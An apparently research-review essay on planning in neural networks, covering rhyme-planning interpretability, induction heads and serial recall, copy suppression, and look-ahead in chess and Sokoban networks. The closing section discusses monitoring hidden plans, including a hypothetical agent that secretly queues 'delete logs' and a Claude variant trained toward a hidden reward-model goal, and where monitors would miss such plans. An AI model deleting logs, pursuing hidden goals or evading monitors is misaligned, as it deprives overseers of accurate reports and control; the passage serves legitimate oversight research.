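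*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Jatin Nainani and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about the carrot couplet itself. They gave it to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature for a later word as planning only if suppressing it changes both that word and the ones before it, starting with the very next token. No feature met this standard, and features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation, in which sound and meaning combine at the end to select the word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected much the same of Claude.

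The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 short Python problems that it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not assign the rest to either. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. Just before the model wrote a comma, which it needed only to specify what to sort by, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When the feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

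The base version of this model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning. In one failure, it had features active for two later tokens, "2" and a minus sign. Like "rabbit" and "habit", these tokens were alternatives, each belonging to a different formula. Suppressing the features for the minus sign led the model to the correct formula.

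### Why the studies disagree

Studies of how language models write couplets disagree about planning. Researchers have concluded that it is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, that it is rare even in models with 14 billion, and that a model with 2 billion improvises. The table compares their experiments.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Where the change worked | Words before the rhyme |
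|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for exact words | Line break | Changed to suit the new word |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Average state for a rhyme family | Last word of the first line; line break mainly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Changed, and led to the new rhyme |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Features for rhyme sounds | End of the first line, in larger models | Changed, but suited the new rhyme no better |
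| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Features for words or their endings | Last token before the rhyme | Already in the prompt |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Features for exact words | Last token before the rhyme | No change found |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both require backward planning, but they measure it differently. The regeneration test removes the first line and all steering, so any preference for the rhyme has to come from the wording of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while they compared the two wordings. Steering strong enough to impose the rhyme on either wording can hide a modest difference between them, so their test may miss weak backward planning. The regeneration test may instead count a line as planned when it only happened to end where the rhyme fit. Nainani and colleagues set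 the strictest standard. They require a single group of features to promote the later word and also change the next token, so a word represented in advance without affecting the words around it would not count.

The position of the change matters at least as much. Steering the last word of the first line alters the model's record of what it has to rhyme with, which any model needs in order to rhyme. A line break has no sound of its own, so if changing the model's state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved the information to the line break and used it. Far fewer models count as planners by this test. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui, who did not include Gemma2, found one only in Gemma3 27B.

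Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is larger than either and did not depend on the line break. A model could also store its plan somewhere other than the line break. Gemma3 27B could still rhyme when Maar and colleagues prevented it from attending to only the line break or only the last word, but not when they blocked both. A model that stores its plan at the last word would fail a test at the line break even if it planned just as well.

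Differences in method add to the confusion. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced backward from its last word, which can uncover features that prepare for a word without directly promoting it. Jacopin searched for features that promote a given word, which are likely to act close to the output. In the first paper, Jacopin also tried six methods that work without a transcoder, including contrastive steering and activation patching. None redirected Gemma 2 2B to a chosen rhyme word, and Jacopin concluded that such methods could not detect planning. The July correction limited this claim to the six methods tested, citing results from Maar and colleagues.

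Much of that contrast is probably explained by what was being changed. Maar and colleagues tried to replace one rhyme sound with another, so any of several words counted as a success. When they tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme with each other, they could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B. Gemma2 9B also has a sparse feature that is active on words rhyming with "night" and again at the line break after such a word, but not at the end of the completed couplet. The smaller model seems to prepare mainly a sound and choose the word later.

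Separating these questions resolves much of the disagreement. All the models that rhyme retain the sound of the first line, and in many of them it influences the second line before the end. A few copy it to the line break. Among these couplet experiments, only those on Claude show a model representing a particular word at the line break and shaping the second line to lead up to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was two years old in late 2026, so we can infer little from the results about how far ahead current frontier models plan.

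### What the interventions say about a queue

The best-supported signature of competitive queuing is a common code for items. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected came from a different poem and responds to the word "green" in many contexts. Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features also represent the word when the model is not planning it. So the same representation can serve for a word the model reads and a word it plans to write. But the planned words in these experiments were nearly always at the end of a line or right after a short function word, and nobody has moved one word through several places in a planned sequence to see whether its code stays the same. Kim and Lee also had to pass the vowel direction through a trained map before it worked one token earlier, which suggests that the sound of an expected word may have a different direction from the sound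 of the current word.

The evidence for parallel activation covers at most two successive words. "Accountant" is active when the model is about to write "an", but no one has used a single earlier state to change the second, third and fourth words of a phrase separately. Finding "rabbit" active at the line break does not show that "hunger" and "starving" are active there too. The model could plan only the rhyme word, which it needs early, and choose the others as it goes.

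No intervention has tested the activation gradient. The researchers made a word stronger or weaker to see whether it appeared. They did not measure whether successive words had graded strengths, or swap the strengths of two words to see whether the words changed places. The closest result comes from injecting "rabbit" into Claude, where a stronger word did not appear earlier. A fair test would need two words that the model was already going to write and that could appear in either order.

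Response suppression is also untested. The "rabbit" features in Claude became inactive long before the model wrote "rabbit", so writing the word did not switch them off. To test for suppression, researchers would have to track a planned word's features after the model writes the word, then reactivate them to see whether the model repeats it. The remaining signature, a tendency to swap neighbors and return to skipped items, can be tested only in a model that makes ordering errors. The models in these experiments often failed to rhyme, but that does not by itself show that planned words came out in the wrong order.

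## Order errors, copying and suppression after output in language models

Researchers can give a language model a version of the serial recall task by showing it a list and having it write the list out in order. Unlike a person recalling a list from memory, the model can consult the original throughout, so researchers can learn little from a perfect copy about how the model produced it.

### Induction heads

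Suppose a text contains the list A B C D, and the model has started to repeat it and has just written its second B. A transformer can find the C with induction heads, a type of attention head that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked to models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, describe two heads working together:

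1. As the model reads the list, a "previous-token head" in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The hidden state at C now includes the information that B came just before.
2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer looks for positions whose record matches B, and finds C.
3. The induction head copies C into the current hidden state, which raises C's score as the next token.
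4. Once the program has output C, the same steps lead from C to D.

This is very close to associative chaining. Each item triggers the next, and D doesn't have to be active until the model has written C. If the model wrote C right after A, the match on C would lead it to write D next, and B would never appear.

Induction heads may use more context than a strict chain. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues compared them with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), a theory of human free recall, in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024). CMR updates its context by the same kind of rule as CRU, Logan's context retrieval theory, with a weight $\beta$ on each new item. At $\beta = 1$, the context contains only the latest item, and recall becomes a strict chain. At $\beta = 0.7$, the context still contains traces of earlier items, so recall usually moves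 forward but sometimes skips an item.

Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR to attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best-fitting values of $\beta$ for the induction heads were below 1 and in the range found in people. After the second B, attention scores were higher for tokens near the first B than for distant ones, and higher for tokens after it than for tokens before it. C and D can therefore both be active, with C stronger. This looks like an activation gradient, but CRU also predicts it without a queue.

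The gradient also mostly disappears before it can affect the output. Ji-An and colleagues measured attention scores before softmax, which turns a score difference of 3 into a 20-fold difference in weight. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues measured output probabilities in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026). They gave models 500 common words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability of each word coming next. People who have just recalled a word favor its neighbors on both sides. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma favored only the word that had followed it in the list, and Llama's probabilities were nearly flat. Even the highest peak, in the base version of Gemma, was about 7 percent, so one repeated word is a weak cue to start copying.

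A second experiment tested serial recall directly. Each prompt contained lists of 14 different letters, each followed by a copy, and ended with a new list to reproduce. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B followed a letter with the correct next one 98 and 97 percent of the time, while Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task. When Bajaj and colleagues switched off the 50 attention heads that behaved most like induction heads, Llama's accuracy fell to 28 percent. It was 90 percent when they switched off 50 other heads at random. The results are harder to interpret when more heads are switched off, because Qwen failed completely with 100 random heads off. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

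The preference for the next item seems to emerge early in training. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), it grew about tenfold after roughly 1,000 training steps. Switching off the induction heads, about 5 percent of all heads, eliminated it.

### Losing the place

If each item in a sequence simply triggers the next, errors should occur where an item has more than one possible successor. Lashley illustrated this with a sentence in which the sound "right" recurs, as in "mill-wright" and "thinks it right", and is followed by different words. A transformer can in principle use the whole text to tell the occurrences of a repeated item apart, but in practice repetition causes errors.

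Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even with repeated characters, but did worse at copying them in reverse. The researchers then had the models copy nonsense Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens, where meaning could not help them predict the next token. They labeled a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. The models made errors mainly at ambiguous tokens. Sometimes a model inserted text that wasn't in the original and did not return to copying it.

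Much stronger models have the same weakness. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of zeros and ones and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50 percent. These were frontier models in mid-2026. Newer ones have since appeared, but the other copying experiments used far older models.

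To test the effect of repetition, Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 digits by repeating a block of 4 to 10 digits and then flipping some digits at random. At a 5 percent chance of flipping each digit, about 60 percent of ten-digit blocks stay intact. The more blocks stayed intact, the less often the models copied the whole string correctly. This makes sense if the model finds its place by matching the last few digits, because in a regular string they match in many places. If the model copied by position number instead, a regular string should be no harder than an irregular one.

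Wen and colleagues then gave small models a better position code, which assigns each token a row and a column so that the model can copy by reading the same column of the row above. With this code, a one-layer model could copy strings up to 1,000 times longer than those it was trained on. This supports their diagnosis, although they had chosen strings with many repeats, and most text that people want copied is easier.

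According to *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), models that transcribe long lists into code may skip items, stop early or drift into repetitive output. A competitive queue would tend to go back to a skipped item, so an item that never appears fits better with a chain that has jumped ahead.

### Labels for order

Models do have codes for order, at least for things they have read. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to keep the two pairs apart. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it adds the same kind of label, a "binding ID", to both members of a pair. The state at a country name $a$ in pair $k$ is then

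$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ is the label. In LLaMA-30B, exchanging the labels of the two countries reduced accuracy from at least 99 percent to 3 percent or less, because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Exchanging the people's labels as well restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

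This resembles position marking more than slot coding. The representation of France, $f(a)$, is the same in either pair, as the fifth signature of a competitive queue requires. In the slots that Xie and colleagues found in monkeys, by contrast, a location's code changed with its rank. The model also confused labels that were close together, as expected if position codes overlap. Feng and Steinhardt found no sign of a primacy gradient. When they moved a country to a later position, its probability went up whichever person it belonged to, so a queue based on these strengths would start with the last country instead of the first.

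Errors from such a code can look like errors of recall. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* moved the representation of a box label in equal steps along the direction for order. Each step should make the model name the contents of the next box. For a list that began "coffee, stone, map, coat, string", the first four steps gave "stone", "map", "map" and "string". Equal steps along a continuous scale don't always land on successive items, so "map" could come out twice and "coat" not at all without any item being suppressed or released.

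Some of the same researchers later found a two-dimensional code. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Sean comes from and where he lives now. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the middle-layer states of the answers formed a grid, with the person's place in the text along one axis and the type of fact along the other. Each cell holds one answer. When Dai and colleagues moved an answer's state across the grid, the score for that answer fell smoothly with distance from its cell. This suggests that the grid coordinates are a label attached to the answer, as in position marking, rather than a separate place where the model stores it, as in slot coding. The better evidence for slot coding is still Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that the current and previous characters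 in a text have unrelated codes.

With longer lists, the position code becomes less reliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". A model can look up the answer to "What does Joe love?" by position (the second group), by the word that goes with it (Joe), or by a direct pointer to "jam". Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in states from another text so that each method pointed to a different group. Their formula for the resulting score of group $i$ is

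$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(i \mid i_P,\sigma^2(i_P)\bigr) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups chosen by position, word and pointer. Each bracket is 1 if the groups match and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ depend on the group, and the spread $\sigma$ of the positional term is largest in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 means identical, this formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the output probabilities of a small Gemma model. Exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

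Position determined the answer almost alone in the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position. People's transposition errors follow the same pattern, which Henson's start-end model would predict. But the near misses appeared because the researchers had made the three methods point to different answers. Normally the word and the pointer lead to the correct group and make up for imprecise information about position. Logan and Cox suggested that people use a similar mixture of methods.

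Confusion between neighbors can also have another cause. In the N-back task, a person or model reads a series of items and judges whether the current one matches the item N places back. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Like people, the models made most of their errors when the current item matched a neighbor of the correct position. Yet on most of the matches they missed, the attention heads responsible for the task were attending to the right item. Interference from competing items then caused the wrong decision. Swaps between neighbors would therefore be weak evidence for a queue in a model, as they are in the brain.

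### Copy suppression

GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has a mechanism that superficially resembles response suppression. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one attention head in the model's second-to-last layer. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it is already in the text. When this happens, the head attends back to "love" in the text and lowers its score as the next token, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's output over ordinary web text.

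| | Response suppression | Copy suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system produces an item | Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text |
| Timing | Right after the item comes out | Just before the token would come out again |
| What it lowers | The item's activation in the plan | The token's score as the next token |
| Effect when copying A B C D | Lets the next item win | Lowers the score of the correct next item |

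Copy suppression is more like a resampling model, in which an item stays active but is blocked at selection. Copy suppression works the same way whether the model or the user wrote the earlier word, and it occurs only if an earlier layer predicts that word again.

The last row of the table matters most for recall, because when a model copies a list, the correct next item is always in the text already, and copy suppression makes that item less likely. In GPT-2 Small, the head that McDougall and colleagues studied also opposed induction more strongly than any other head when the text repeated a random sequence. Something similar may happen in larger models. When Bajaj and colleagues switched off random heads with low induction scores, the correct next word usually became more likely, which would happen if some of those heads suppressed copying. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression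 in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia, but don't know how it works in larger models.

Models also don't seem to avoid a word just because it has occurred. In the experiment with 500 words, the base version of Mistral gave its highest probability to the word it had just read. In a competitive queue, that word should be the weakest. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) tested 13 models on text that repeats a word many times. Immediately after the repetitions, the word's probability rose with the number of repetitions and then leveled off. At a different position after the same text, it rose at first and fell only with further repetition, in all 13 models. Response suppression should lower the probability after the first occurrence.

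### Getting informative errors

Short lists are too easy for language models to make errors that can be compared with people's. The model in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) recognized every word in 12-word lists, so its accuracy didn't vary with position. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) attribute such results to models keeping earlier text in a store that doesn't fade with time, and to similar items interfering with each other less than they do in people.

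Even when a model makes some errors, they may form no pattern to study. Qwen averaged 97 percent in the letter task with a standard deviation of 16 points across prompts, close to the maximum of 17 possible with that average. Nearly all of its errors must therefore have come from one or two of the 50 prompts, where it failed almost completely, and not from occasional swaps.

Harder questions do produce errors of order. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) classified about 15,000 wrong answers from 54 models that had to recall one value from a sequence. Fewer than 1 percent were values that had never appeared, and many were values of the right kind from the wrong position. When later values interfered with an earlier one, wrong answers at low interference tended to come from late in the sequence. When earlier values interfered with a later one, they came from near the beginning. These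 errors look more like a pull toward the competing values than swaps between neighbors. But the models named only one value, so the errors can't show what they would have produced next.

Researchers could also add noise by raising the temperature, which affects only the final sampling step, or by disturbing the hidden states. With a higher temperature, errors will be scattered over the whole list if the other items all have about the same probability, as most words did in Bajaj and colleagues' test. Noise in the hidden states would also disturb the position codes and should cause more confusion between neighboring items, but a queue and a blurred position code both predict that.

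The model's behavior after skipping an item is more informative, and researchers can force a skip by writing C after A in the model's own output, much as in the proposed test with "lamp" and "coin". Induction heads should then make the model continue with D. No one appears to have published counts of how often language models continue with D and how often they return to B. Even if a model did return to B, it might have detected the omission by comparing its copy with the original list. To rule this out, researchers would have to block attention to the original list before the model continues.

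## From ordered output to goal-directed planning

A model could pass every test for a competitive queue without planning in the everyday sense. To copy a list, for example, it has to produce the words in the right order, but it doesn't need to predict the list's consequences or compare it with another list.

Reciting the alphabet is an extreme case of ordered output without goal-directed planning. The letters may form a perfect competitive queue, but people don't choose B as a way to reach Z. Finding a route can involve planning without a queue. A driver at a fork remembers that the road on the right ends at a closed bridge, so the driver turns left. That choice depends on a goal and a prediction about what lies ahead, but it produces only one turn. The driver can work out the next turn at the next fork, so later turns don't have to wait in a queue.

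In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a system as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. A queue holds a sequence and carries it out without evaluating it. Losing the competition in a queue only delays an item, but a planner should never carry out a route that loses to a better one. Graded strengths over future actions could therefore reflect either their order or how good they are.

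### Future moves in a chess network

Games are useful for studying goal-directed planning because researchers know which moves lead to the goal. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats tokens. It normally runs with a program that searches through possible moves, but Jenner and colleagues used the network alone, so any look-ahead had to happen inside it.

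The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, then checkmates with a rook. The first move makes sense only because of the third. To test whether Leela used the third move, they patched in hidden states from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect of any other square, excluding the first move's square and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

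One attention head often moved information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first, the chess equivalent of backward planning. A probe identified the third move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent in an untrained copy of the network.

The second move did not fit the pattern of a queue, because patching its square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may usually be obvious, or that weakening the opponent's best reply does not make the first move worse. Either explanation would make sense if the network represents moves according to how much they matter to its choice. The network also does not have to hold the third move until it is time to play it, because Leela outputs one move, then receives the new position and computes everything again.

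*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Probe accuracy mostly fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly higher than in a random network. But the probes predicted the opponent's fourth move less accurately than the player's fifth. Patching effects followed distance even less closely. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles where the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, as when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. It had hardly any effect where the fourth and fifth moves shared a square. The network therefore represents several future moves at once, but their influence depends on the tactics of the position as well as on how far ahead they are.

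Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play, so they could not say whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz selected about 600 puzzles in which Leela was nearly undecided between two first moves. When Cruz disrupted the square involved in the follow-up to one move, Leela often favored the other. This is some evidence that Leela evaluates alternatives, although Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

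The network may work out a correct plan and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to show which move Leela would choose at each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the last. In these puzzles, the later moves of the winning line were still readable and affected the output. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the first move with a quieter one. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

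### Plans on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

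When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the hidden state to mark the short route as unused and point the player toward the long one. The network solved the level by the long route 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent with random vectors. In another 200 levels, where a box could take either a short or a long route, the success rate was 56 to 81 percent. These experiments give evidence for all three parts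 of the definition of planning, though for evaluation it comes mainly from examples of plans changing.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another network of the same design and found that it stores its plan in particular channels of the hidden state. Each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The map holds many future pushes at once, but they don't need to be ranked, because the box's current position determines which push comes next. This is much like how Terrace's driver finds the hotel in the strange town, except that the Sokoban network has computed the route itself.

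When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the position of a box is not enough, so the network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel. The earlier push inhibits the short-term channel for the later one until the player has made the earlier push, and then the later one takes over. This is close to a competitive queue of two items, but the waiting push has its own channel, as in slot coding, so the order does not depend on which push is stronger.

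The network also removes pushes that it has carried out, but it does so in response to its next input, which shows the player and the box in their new positions. Response suppression in a queue would remove the push as soon as the network produced it, whether or not the box moved.

When two routes are equally good, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other until one route wins and the other disappears instead of waiting its turn. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this inhibition in one such level, and both routes stayed active. The network tends to choose the shorter route because plans grow a few squares at a time and a short route connects first, not because strength reflects length. Pushes early in a route could still be somewhat stronger than later ones, but the network would not need that difference to order them.

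### Choosing a route without writing it down

Language models can also look ahead to choose a single step. In *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026), Xu, Jettkant and Ruis measured how far ahead models can look without writing out their reasoning. The task uses a "star graph", in which several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model sees all the links and has to name the first point on the branch that leads to a given target. If the target is Oak and its branch runs from the start through Ash and Elm, the answer is Ash, which the model can find by working back from Oak to Elm to Ash. All the branches look alike near the start, so a model that can't trace the route can only guess.

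In this task, the model makes a goal-directed choice but doesn't have to order a sequence. It never has to output Elm or Oak, so queuing them would serve no purpose. In a small transformer that solved the task, attention became concentrated on the links between the start and the target, and moved backward along them from layer to layer.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained each model on routes of one fixed length and gave it only the final answer to learn from. They could not train GPT-5.4, so they gave it solved examples in the prompt and switched off its written reasoning.

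| Model | Preparation | Longest route solved above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Further training | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | Further training | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | Further training | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The test is generous because a model only had to beat chance reliably with one of five numbers of branches. Even so, the limit rose by just two steps between the tiny transformer and GPT-4o. Models trained directly on routes of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet some that had learned shorter routes could solve routes of up to eight. The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method from final answers alone. Models trained to write out the steps solved 20-step routes after only 20 training updates.

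Xu, Jettkant and Ruis see this as support for monitoring written reasoning, because a model that can't work through a long plan internally has to write it down. But the limit may not hold under other kinds of training. They cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mix of easy and hard problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. Star graphs also lack the local clues that help in most real tasks, and GPT-5.4 is no longer a frontier model.

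### Represented or reconstructed

A driver who turns left may have considered turning right, or may turn left there out of habit. To tell these cases apart, researchers would like to find a representation of the rejected option in the driver's brain, or in a model's hidden states. In a November preprint, *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) explains why decoding alone can't distinguish them. A hidden state may contain information about a future event that the model never simulated, and the decoder may itself infer the event from other information.

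In Sion's experiments, Gemma-4-31B, an open model, had to choose between two starting actions, A and B, in small networks of states. One action led to a better reward. The experiments tested whether a probe, applied just before the model answered, could identify the second state on the path the model would reject. In the first experiment, the probe identified this state correctly in both versions of a problem 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. But the probe also failed to identify labels that appeared in the prompt, so its low score is little evidence about the model.

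A better probe identified the state on the rejected path with 69 percent accuracy on development data. But only two states were possible at that point, one on each path. A decoder that identified the state on the chosen path and then picked the other one reached 82 percent, without any direct information about the rejected path. The probe's accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the model represented the rejected state.

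To block this shortcut, Sion built pairs of problems in which the rejected path split in two. One branch led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the second problem swapped them. The model's choice and the hidden states at the two candidate labels were identical in both problems. A decoder given only this information would have to give the same answer both times, so its accuracy could not average more than 50 percent. When the decoder was also given the model's state just before the answer, its accuracy was 52.1 percent, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.18). The same method identified a state on the chosen path 88.6 percent of the time, so the probe could decode at least some information about paths.

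The model may still have considered the rejected path, because the probe read only one position and could have missed a path stored elsewhere or in another form. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports information about unused routes in small transformers, but those routes were also correct, whereas one of the paths available to Sion's model was worse. A model may well need to represent only that a path is worse, without keeping the path's details until it chooses.

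To support a stronger claim, Sion recommends changing the rejected future while keeping everything else as constant as possible, and ruling out decoders that could reconstruct that future. To show that the model actively computes the future, researchers would also have to make the search harder and track how the model's internal states change. To show that this future guides the model's choice, they would need an intervention like the one Bush and colleagues made in Sokoban.

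### What a queue could add to monitoring

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's written reasoning will therefore miss more. If models hold a queue of upcoming actions in their hidden states, reading it might reveal some of what those monitors miss. If an agent wrote that it would run tests and report the results, but its hidden states held "run tests, delete logs, report", the extra step would be a useful warning.

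Knowing an agent's next few words in advance would add little, though, because the software that runs the agent can hold back each command until the model has finished writing it, and a second program can check the whole command before it runs. This requires no access to hidden states. Finding a queue would be useful only if it revealed actions beyond the next check, and the evidence for successive planned words in language models covers at most two at a time.

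A monitor that treated any queue as a sign of planning would often raise false alarms. The clearest queues may well appear when a model recites memorized text, such as the alphabet, a software license or a poem, because every later item is already certain. A monitor could ignore queues with harmless contents, but harmful words also appear in fiction, quotations and refusals. And as the chess puzzles show, a network can represent a course of action in detail and then do something else.

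Even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem if harmful plans are rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 carries out a hidden plan, and a detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In a million responses, it would catch 90 plans and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The monitor would also miss many plans. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude to aim at pleasing reward models, and an abstract goal like this can shape every response without putting any particular word in a queue. In the star-graph task, the steps that justify the answer never appear in the output. A model like Leela, which chooses each move afresh, can pursue a goal for a whole game without carrying a queue from one move to the next.

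Monitors would miss other plans because of where or how the model stores them. In the rhyme experiments, Claude's planned word was active at the line break but not in the words that followed, so a monitor that read only the latest hidden state would have missed it for most of the line. Reading every earlier position would help, but it would also create more chances for false alarms. A single shared decoder could also miss a plan stored in slots.

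Changing the consequences of an action is probably a better way to detect goal-directed planning than looking for a queue. If the bridge on the right reopens and the road on the left closes, a driver who plans will turn right at the fork, while one repeating a memorized route will turn left as before. Bush and colleagues ran a version of this test by making walls appear and disappear on the Sokoban board, and they gave examples in which the network changed its plan. Before releasing a language model, developers could similarly change a distant outcome and check whether the first step changes too. They could then look in the hidden states for whatever carried the difference, whether or not it was a queue.
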